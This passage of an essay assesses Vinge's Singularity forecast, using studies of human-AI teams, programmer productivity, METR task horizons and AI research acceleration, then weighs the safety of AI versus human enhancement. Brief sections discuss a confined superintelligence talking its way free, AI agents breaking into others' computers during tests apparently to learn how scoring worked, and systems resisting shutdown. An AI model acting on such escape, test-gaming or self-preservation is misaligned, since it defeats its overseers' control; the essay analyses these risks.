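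Most of those experiments used older AI that classified images or made predictions. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI, the kind that writes text and code. They found 420 papers, and the pattern was the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 70 per cent of scores from unaided people, but only about 36 per cent of scores from the better partner working alone. This interval overlaps the earlier one, so the lower figure in 2026 does not show that teams are getting worse.

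A simple calculation shows how a competent person can lower a machine's score. Suppose that a program answers questions and a person checks each answer. The program is right a fraction *a* of the time. She corrects a fraction *c* of its wrong answers, but also spoils a fraction *f* of its right ones. The team's score is

a + (1 − a)c − af

and she improves on the program only if

a < c / (c + f)

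Suppose a person checks an AI program's answers, correcting half of the errors but spoiling a tenth of the right answers. If the program is right 60 per cent of the time, the two together score 74 per cent. If it is right 90 per cent of the time, they score 86 per cent, which is worse than the program alone. Her checking helps only when the program's accuracy is below about 83 per cent, because a better program leaves her fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil, even if her skill stays the same. To improve on a program that is right 99 per cent of the time while still correcting half of its errors, she could spoil no more than about one right answer in 200.

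This may also explain why teams did better in the 2026 analysis when the humans and the AI handled different parts of a task. A person who does her own part isn't second-guessing the machine. But Vaccaro and colleagues caution that such comparisons between studies are exploratory. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the update came from experiments that also tested the AI alone, and the experiments differed greatly. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 at each stage. Because peer review takes time, many of the experiments probably used weaker AI systems than those of late 2026.

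### Trials with programmers

Programming matters more to the Singularity than most of these tasks, because programmers build the tools that are supposed to help build better ones. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at Google in which AI reduced the time 96 engineers spent on a complex task by about 21 per cent, though with a wide margin of error.

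A trial with experienced programmers gave the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited 16 developers with an average of five years' experience on their own projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI for each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24 per cent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

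The sample was small, and the confidence interval for the extra time ran from 2 to 39 per cent. The developers also knew their projects very well, which left the AI less to contribute. But the gap between what the developers believed and what was measured is a good reason to be cautious about any study that only asks people how much AI helps them.

METR (2026) followed this up with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who had taken part in the earlier study finished 18 per cent faster (confidence interval: 38 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower), and the 47 newcomers finished 4 per cent faster (15 per cent faster to 9 per cent slower). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

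METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Such tasks would have shown the largest gains, so the true speedup is probably higher than measured. The researchers had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably also made the data less reliable.

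In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

### A company that doubled its output

The best evidence on longer use comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told the engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. His measure was the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes adding to the shared code, and a colleague usually reviews it before it is added. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and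 April 2026.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change in output over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Starting to use AI raised output by about 12 per cent. Output kept rising as developers used AI more, and the main estimate for April 2026 is 1.46 times the earlier level. Without the correction for company-wide changes, average output rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests a month, so the company reached its target in the tenth month.

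The gain does not seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces, because the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of it. However, nobody assigned AI to developers at random. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adopting AI at only 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly different from zero, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on AI. The number of pull requests does not measure how much the new code is worth.

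The extra code also had to be reviewed. The company's total output of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. Humans reviewed 68 per cent of pull requests, down from 89 per cent, and left written comments on 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, but problems that take longer to appear would not show up in that figure.

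Other projects show a similar tendency. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The review rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did, although this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor. The rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who direct many AI agents at once.

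At the software company, review had stayed at human speed while the rest of the work got faster, and within a year the company had automated much of the review. Its engineers were still more productive than before, but partly because people were less involved.

### Where a human partner still helps

Augmentation leads only as long as a human with a machine outperforms the machine alone. Experiments that compare people with and without AI cannot test this because they don't measure how well the AI does alone. The studies of programmers all have this limitation, so they show that AI makes people more productive but not that the people are still needed.

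| Evidence | Human with AI, against human alone | Human with AI, against AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle chess, 2005 | Better | Better |
| Chess today | Far better | No clear advantage |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | Better, g = 0.64 | Better if the human is the stronger partner, worse if the AI is |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | Better, g = 0.53 | Worse than the better of the two, g = −0.35 |
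| Becker and colleagues | 19 per cent slower | Not tested |
| METR's follow-up | 4 to 18 per cent faster, but unreliable | Not tested |
| He and colleagues | About 1.5 times the output | Not tested |

In 2026, what an AI assistant adds to human ability depends on the task. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, AI alone was clearly better than people alone at choosing among given answers, as in many diagnoses and forecasts. A person who checks every AI answer on such tasks is likely to lower the score. People and AI performed about equally well at creating something, such as a text or a design, which leaves more room for useful collaboration.

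People still seem to contribute a lot to large, old software projects, too. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44 per cent in code begun since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older code, an increase that could have been chance. Much of what one needs to know about an old system is known only to the people who maintain it. The slowdown that Becker and colleagues found was also in mature projects.

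In open-source projects, people and AI together get pull requests closed faster than either does alone, according to *On Autopilot?* (2026). Most of those requests closed without explicit review, so it is unclear whether the human improved the code or other people were more willing to accept it with a person's name attached.

How long people keep these advantages depends on how much AI systems can do alone, including in AI research. An AI system overtakes a human-AI team at a given task once it is good enough that human corrections do more harm than good, even if it is not better than people at everything.

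### What happens to unaided skill

Working with AI may also make people worse at working without it. Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot solved 48 per cent more of the practice problems, but scored 17 per cent lower on an exam without it than students who had practised without one. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop.

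Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, half with an AI assistant and half without. The half with AI finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the library, while the others averaged 67 per cent. Those who asked the assistant for explanations tended to score higher than those who let it write the code.

These experiments concern people who were still learning. For established skills, the best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Krzysztof Budzyń and his colleagues compared examinations done without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from about 28 to 22 per cent. The patients and the workload may have changed between the two periods, so this is weaker evidence than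 a randomised trial. The developers' refusal to work without AI doesn't settle whether they lost skill either, because they may still have been able to do the work without it.

A loss of skill would matter most for checking the machine's work. He and colleagues note that the ability to evaluate and debug AI-written code is concentrated among experienced developers, who learned to program largely without such help. Suppose the next generation of checkers corrected 30 per cent of a program's errors, where the present one corrects half, and wrongly changed as many right answers as before. The break-even point, the accuracy above which checking does more harm than good, would fall from 83 per cent to 75. A program that was right 80 per cent of the time would then do better without the checkers, even though it had not improved.

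## Vinge's forecast and the pace of machine progress

How soon a program can work without human checkers depends on how fast programs improve, and Vinge was unusually willing to give dates. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, he wrote that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence. In the body of the essay, he made the stronger claim that people would create it in that time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years, so Vinge committed himself to a date between 2005 and 2030.

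The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. That model did well on many professional exams, but hardly anyone thought it more intelligent than people in general. The stronger claim therefore failed, but the window has about four years left. The claim about "means" is harder to test, because people can't be sure they have the means to build something until they have built it.

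### A forecast based on hardware

Besides extrapolating the growth of computing power, Vinge relied on estimates of when computers would match the brain. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away, between 2002 and 2032, which is almost the same as Vinge's window. A more optimistic minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain, while the pessimists thought the gap could be as large as a factor of ten billion.

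Supercomputers have since become much faster, as Vinge expected. When the TOP500 ranking first appeared in June 1993, the fastest machine was a Thinking Machines computer that performed about 60 billion operations per second. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed a thousand times that speed in November 2004, and twenty years later El Capitan, in California, reached about 29 million times the 1993 speed. If the optimists were right, parity came just before Vinge's window opened. If the gap was really ten billion, hardware still had to improve about 340-fold after 2024, which would take until about 2035 at the average rate since 1993.

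Vinge expected machine minds to arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain, because developing the software would involve many false starts. He also thought the breakthrough might surprise the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". Language models gained many of their abilities in a similar way, as developers trained larger versions of much the same design.

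In his 2010 talk, Vinge said that hardware still seemed to be following Moravec's projection, and he did not change the dates of his forecast. He told his audience of AI researchers that they would probably achieve everything the optimists had hoped for. If they didn't, he added, the remaining problems would themselves be revelations.

### What would fulfil it

Vinge's 2010 standard requires a machine to surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension, so superhuman results in a single field do not meet it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016, but neither could do anything else. A machine that could prove theorems beyond any mathematician but could not judge a short story would also fall short.

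Vinge's argument for a runaway requires only a greater-than-human intelligence that drives progress. A machine that was better than people at AI research could do this even if it lacked other abilities, such as literary judgment, and it might then remove its own weaknesses. It could therefore set off the events Vinge predicted before it surpassed people at everything. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 concerns software and AI research, and bears on this narrower kind of superiority.

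### Time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of progress in AI agents, the time horizon. An agent's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation calculates it:

1. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times.
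2. The agent makes six independent attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time.

One can write the curve as

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon, and k is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. The best models of early 2025 had horizons of around 110 minutes, and that figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

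The method needs tasks that the agent often fails. The original set ran from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and it began to run short of tasks that were hard for the best models. When METR (2026) re-estimated results for 14 models on a larger set introduced in January 2026, most stayed within their earlier margins of error, but the larger set did not solve the shortage of hard tasks. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

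Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that included much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the length kept doubling at that rate, it would grow from 40 hours in November 2026 to about 250 years of full-time work by the end of 2030. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about two and a half years. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown, but it notes that a curve that eventually levels off looks exponential at first. The data so far therefore can't show where a ceiling might be.

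A horizon of a week does not mean that a model can do any week of human work. The contractors knew little about each task beforehand, so their times resemble those of a new employee rather than an expert. The tasks are also mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found similar exponential trends in other areas, including self-driving, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

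The November update therefore included work that requires judgement. In one test, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works best when a computer can check the answer. A choice of research direction is hard to check this way because it may take years to find out whether it was good. These results are strong evidence against any claim that machines had surpassed people in all areas by late 2026.

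### The same abilities at work

AI companies have started to publish figures on how their researchers use agents, but outsiders can't check most of these figures. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude wrote 80 per cent of its code. The bottleneck had moved to human review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level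 planning.

A November update, also titled *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), estimated how often agents finish tasks on their own. Between March and October the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for those taking four to eight. An intern who finished only a third of the longer tasks alone would need a lot of supervision, though OpenAI's definition allows for that. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the software that runs finished models.

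The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam thinks such figures discredit the exponential charts. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real research tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, but the gap remained.

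A large gap may not matter much by itself, because on an exponential trend a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, which would take a little over two years at four months each. Naam's stronger claim is that the gap is growing. A rough test is to draw the type of curve METR uses through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
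|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Calculated length at 50 per cent success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Calculated length at 80 per cent success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The calculation is crude, especially for the 80 per cent figures, which lie far below the task lengths in the data. Still, it suggests how both sides can be right. The length of real tasks that agents complete half the time grows almost as fast as METR's horizon, but the length they can handle reliably hardly grows. In METR's tests, the two lengths grow at very similar rates. In real work, unclear instructions and broken tools presumably cause failures on short tasks as well as long ones. OpenAI's staff may also have given agents harder jobs as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

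Reliability matters for a runaway. When an agent succeeds half the time, somebody still has to find out which half.

### Is AI research speeding up?

Even perfect agents might not make the whole of AI research much faster, since experiments take time and computers are scarce. The closest outside look at this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the organisation access to internal data and staff. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

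METR estimated that the pace of progress had roughly doubled overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed around 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. People still directed the work and used AI mainly as an assistant.

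In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, but the two figures are easier to reconcile than they seem. If AI made people 12 times as fast at half of their work and no faster at the rest, the whole would go only 1.8 times as fast:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5/12) ≈ 1.8

The estimates have risen quickly. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times only six weeks earlier. The figure for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes unreleased models. In a separate document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed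 the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that the details might help others go faster. METR itself warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Their finding makes the 80 per cent figure less secure, though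 it doesn't directly contradict METR, which ruled out only training compute.

OpenAI's progress looks much steadier. According to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the frontier has advanced by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch's index. That is only 17 per cent faster than Epoch's own estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's specialists also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, though one said that an agent had suggested important ones.

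### Faster progress and self-sustaining progress

A company can double its pace without starting a runaway. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if no one adds researchers or computers. In their model, A is the efficiency of AI algorithms, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, and they produce more capable models, which help with the search. Growth accelerates on its own if

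a + b × c > 1

Each letter is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The direct effect of existing algorithms on the rate of improvement is a, their effect on the capability of models is b, and the effect of that capability on the rate of improvement is c. The left-hand side corresponds to the exponent p in the earlier growth equation. For example, if a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and c is 0.6, the left-hand side is 0.9 and growth gradually slows. Raising c to 1 increases it to 1.1.

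Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each additional point on Epoch's index has raised the productivity of AI research by about 9 per cent since the launch of coding agents. In their model, acceleration can sustain itself only if the gain is at least 15 per cent per point. At 14 points a year, a 9 per cent gain would multiply research productivity by 3.3 in a year, and a 15 per cent gain would multiply it by seven. Their estimate, which they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. If today's engineers also overestimate, the true gain is even further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues found that the gain per point has been increasing, and they did not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

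METR's later finding of a doubling measures how fast progress is, not whether progress can keep accelerating without more inputs, so it doesn't overturn theirs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction with a separate model, in which rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Improvements that companies share can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is.

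| Measure in 2026 | Value | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test task that leading models can finish | About a working week | METR, relayed by the press |
| Code at Anthropic that Claude writes | 80 per cent | Anthropic |
| Research tasks of 4–8 hours that agents finish alone | 35 per cent | OpenAI |
| Real research tasks with 80 per cent success | 9 and 16 minutes | Naam, from Google's and OpenAI's data |
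| Rise in Anthropic's rate of progress | 1.9 times | METR, from Anthropic's data |
| Gain in research productivity per index point | 9 per cent, with a threshold of 15 | Cunningham and colleagues |

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Current forecasts disagree partly because they concern different events. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, but the company has an interest in appearing close to this target. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI systems can, by the end of 2027, complete software tasks that would take a person more than a year. Its leaders have since revised their forecasts. Judging by the speed of research, Mowshowitz considers METR's findings at Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. Naam looks instead at the length of the tasks that agents can do,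 which he thinks the scenario overestimates more than a hundredfold.

A question on the forecasting site Metaculus gives an unusually concrete definition of the first general AI system. A single system must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on exam questions and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its parts. In early 2025, forecasters gave even odds of this happening by about 2031. The definition is stricter than Vinge's in one respect, because a machine could transform research without being able to build a model car. But it requires only human-level performance, and Vinge predicted more.

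Changing only the wording of a question can shift a forecast by decades. In 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming science continued without major disruption. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116, although an occupation is little more than a collection of tasks.

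| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 and 2010 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, original scenario | AI completes software tasks of more than a year | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | Automated AI researcher under human supervision | March 2028 |
| Metaculus, early 2025 | One system passes all four tests | About 2031, at even odds |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047, at even odds |
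| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Every occupation fully automatable | 2116, at even odds |

Forecasts like these also assume that people let the work continue. Cunningham and colleagues note that politics and regulation could slow deployment substantially. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that even OpenAI's chief scientist hopes the industry will slow down.

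### Why augmentation has so few forecasts

Almost no comparable forecasts exist for enhanced humans. The available dates are mostly for techniques, such as making human eggs and sperm from stem cells in the 2030s or editing many genes in about 30 years. Kurzweil's forecast of brains linked to the cloud is an exception, but it depends on nanobots. Forecasters have no equivalent of the Metaculus question for when enhancement will first make a person clearly more intelligent than every unenhanced human.

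One reason is that forecasters have no series of results on human augmentation to extend. Researchers run new AI models on the same tests every few months, and each model adds a point to the chart. An equivalent chart for augmentation would need people with successive enhancements and a measure of how far each had moved beyond the human range. Nobody has done so yet, so every point would be zero, and forecasters couldn't use the chart to estimate when progress will begin.

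Some forms of augmentation have a record of improvement, but they are approaching known limits. Choosing among ten embryos with current genetic scores already gives most of the gain that a perfect score for common variants would give, and an implant that decodes attempted speech can't be faster than ordinary speech. Machine intelligence may also have limits, but nobody knows where they are.

Machines also improve with inputs that investors can buy in advance, so a forecaster can use planned data centres to estimate how much computing power will be available in 2028. Money can't make children grow up faster. Working with AI is the only kind of augmentation that improves at the machines' pace, so a forecast for it depends mostly on the forecast for AI.

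## Which route is safer, and whether enhancement should come first

Enhancement may be worth waiting for if it is safer, even if it is much slower than machine progress. Enhanced people might be less likely than a superhuman machine to turn on everyone else, and they might know how to build such a machine properly. Vinge examined the safety of both routes in 1993 and found neither reassuring.

### Confinement, rules and bans

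K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine a superhuman machine and safely examine its results. Vinge answered with his story of the prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly than he does. They let him talk because they want his help, and over several years he could devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free.

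The jailers are at risk because they can't check advice they don't understand. But some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. For example, a simple program can verify a mathematical proof written in a formal language, even if no person could have written it. A machine that gave only such answers would be much safer, but its owners would get no advice on medicine, business or war.

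Vinge was no more hopeful about built-in rules, such as the laws against harming people that Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey. He found the idea wonderful, because a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's abilities could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. But he thought rules strict enough to be safe would leave a machine clearly less able than one without them, so competition would favour the dangerous kind. Whether it would depends on how much the rules reduce a machine's usefulness. Customers want a machine that follows instructions, so some safety measures make it more competitive. Competition is more likely to weaken the measures that protect only people other than the customer.

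Vinge thought bans would fail for the same reason. Even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", he argued, progress would continue, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a ban only ensures somebody else gets them first. This fits poorly with his reply to Good that an ultraintelligent machine would be nobody's tool. A government that believed him would have no reason to want the machine first, since it would lose control along with everyone else. A ban could therefore hold if every government agreed with Vinge, but it would fail if one expected to stay in control, or wanted the most profitable systems short of the danger point without knowing where that point was.

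Confinement has already failed with machines far less intelligent than those Vinge described. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests.

Vinge thought something worse than extinction might follow. He asked readers to consider the different ways people treat animals. Superhuman minds might still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, and might build some so single-minded that a person like them would be put in a mental hospital today. Vinge liked Good's "Meta-Golden Rule", that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us, but found it hard to say what anyone would gain by following it. Enhanced people would also have to decide whether to follow this rule in how they treat everyone else.

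### Why augmentation disappointed him

Vinge had hoped that intelligence amplification (IA) would be clearly safer, because people would take part in the change themselves. After reviewing his own proposals, he was sure only that they might give us more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that IA for individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the reprinted version of the essay, Vinge presents the point as his own.

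He also worried that enhancement would amplify a tendency to treat competition as deadly, which humans acquired over millions of years of evolution, though today losers can often copy the winners' methods and join their businesses. A creature built from scratch might be much more benign than one with a core "based on fang and talon". Even the egalitarian version, in which the internet wakes up along with all of humanity, can look like a nightmare. Vinge cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which the people of Earth have merged into a single mind.

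Vinge (2005) said his friend Mike Gannis had made a good case for fearing IA on these grounds. Gannis added that if people were going to turn themselves into gods, he would trust only himself to go first. Vinge accepted the objection, though not Gannis's choice of himself, and suggested two ways to reduce the danger. The first was to strongly encourage public research on IA, because nobody could ban secret military research on it. The second was to let as many people as possible benefit, partly because humanity as a whole is wiser than any small group.

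Vinge made these suggestions as part of a broader case for a soft takeoff. He thought a hard takeoff might come without obvious warning, as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race, and he found it very difficult to be optimistic about any of these. IA might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. It might not slow the transition, but it could allow some thought and control. Five years later, Vinge said more explicitly that extreme IA would not be especially safe if it happened abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that IA could also proceed gradually.

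On this account, most of the safety comes from the slow pace, and a machine that improved slowly would offer much of the same protection. Biological enhancement has the advantage of being slow whether or not anyone wants it to be. But gradual enhancement does not produce a soft takeoff if machines are improving quickly at the same time, because the fastest route determines the speed of the takeoff.

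Wide sharing also takes time. *Existential risk of misaligned intelligence augmentation* notes that an advanced brain interface might take a few years to spread through rich countries and much longer to reach poor ones. Even a method that began with a thousand users and doubled that number every year would need 23 years to reach everyone on Earth. If a better version came out every three years, the earliest users could be seven versions ahead of the last. The same article warns that groups with democratic aims would also feel pressure to take shortcuts if they feared losing a race. An elite could therefore form without anyone planning it.

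### Whether enhanced people keep human values

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), are more confident about enhanced people. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone if companies built it with present methods. In its online companion, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they describe humans as "pre-aligned". Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, and nobody knows how to do it reliably for a machine more intelligent than its makers. A moderately enhanced person would still have much the same brain architecture and emotions as anyone else.

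Yudkowsky and Soares attach conditions to enhancement. The people enhanced should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in an institution with well-designed incentives. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that worrying about a power grab is reasonable. They also want only a limited enhancement, perhaps one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or John von Neumann. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a similar limit, at seven standard deviations above the mean, or about one person in a trillion, and argues that going further would be an unnecessary risk.

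A shared brain architecture makes another person's motives easier to understand, but it does not make those motives good, since tyrants and poisoners have the same architecture. Enhanced people might also differ from the average person in more than intelligence. *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that people who adopt a controversial technology early may be unusually reckless or overconfident, and that parents who choose it may want to enlist their children in a cause. If society persecuted enhanced people, some might lose any loyalty to it.

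The reassurance also weakens as the enhancement grows. In a discussion titled *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, a commenter suggested that a far more intelligent person might think deeply about morality and come to hold different values. If she couldn't explain her reasons to anyone else, she might feel forced to hide them. Experience with ordinary people can't rule this out. So the best evidence for shared values covers only modest enhancement, which might not be enough to produce a strongly superhuman mind.

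Testing would help, but people are hard to test. If none of *n* people betrays a trust, we can be 95 per cent confident that the underlying rate of betrayal is below about 3/*n*. A clean record among 100 enhanced adults would therefore still be consistent with a rate of up to 3 per cent, and building up that record could take decades. A million clean test runs of a program would lower the limit to three in a million, but this applies outside testing only if the program behaves the same way there. People can also pretend during a test, though few could have kept up the pretence since childhood in front of family and teachers.

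A hidden flaw also does more damage in software, because every copy has it. A hundred people are unlikely to turn on their employers at the same moment, which makes them safer, but only as long as they think independently. *HIA and X-risk part 2* warns that a first generation of enhanced people could become a close community with the same blind spots.

### Whether a designed mind would be more benign

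Vinge's argument about "fang and talon" covers only the aggression that evolution gave us. Humans also inherited sympathy, love for their children and some sense of fairness. A mind built from scratch would lack these too, unless somebody put them in.

A machine can be dangerous without being aggressive. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. METR investigated OpenAI's 2026 case, in which agents broke into someone else's computers, and found that the agents seemed to be mainly after information about how the test was scored.

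Today's leading AI systems are not really built from scratch in Vinge's sense either, because developers train them on enormous amounts of human writing, which contains plenty of deadly competition. Machines may also face a selection process of their own. In 2010 Vinge asked what the unit of natural selection would be in the new era, and thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. If companies keep only the designs that win customers, and restraint reduces sales, then by Vinge's own argument about rules the surviving machines would be the less restrained ones. This selection could act much faster than the evolution that gave humans their baggage over millions of years, because companies replace their models every few months.

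A designed mind could still turn out kinder than any human, but its lack of an evolutionary past doesn't guarantee that it will. For modest gains in intelligence, enhancing a human with a known history seems safer.

### More people able to do harm

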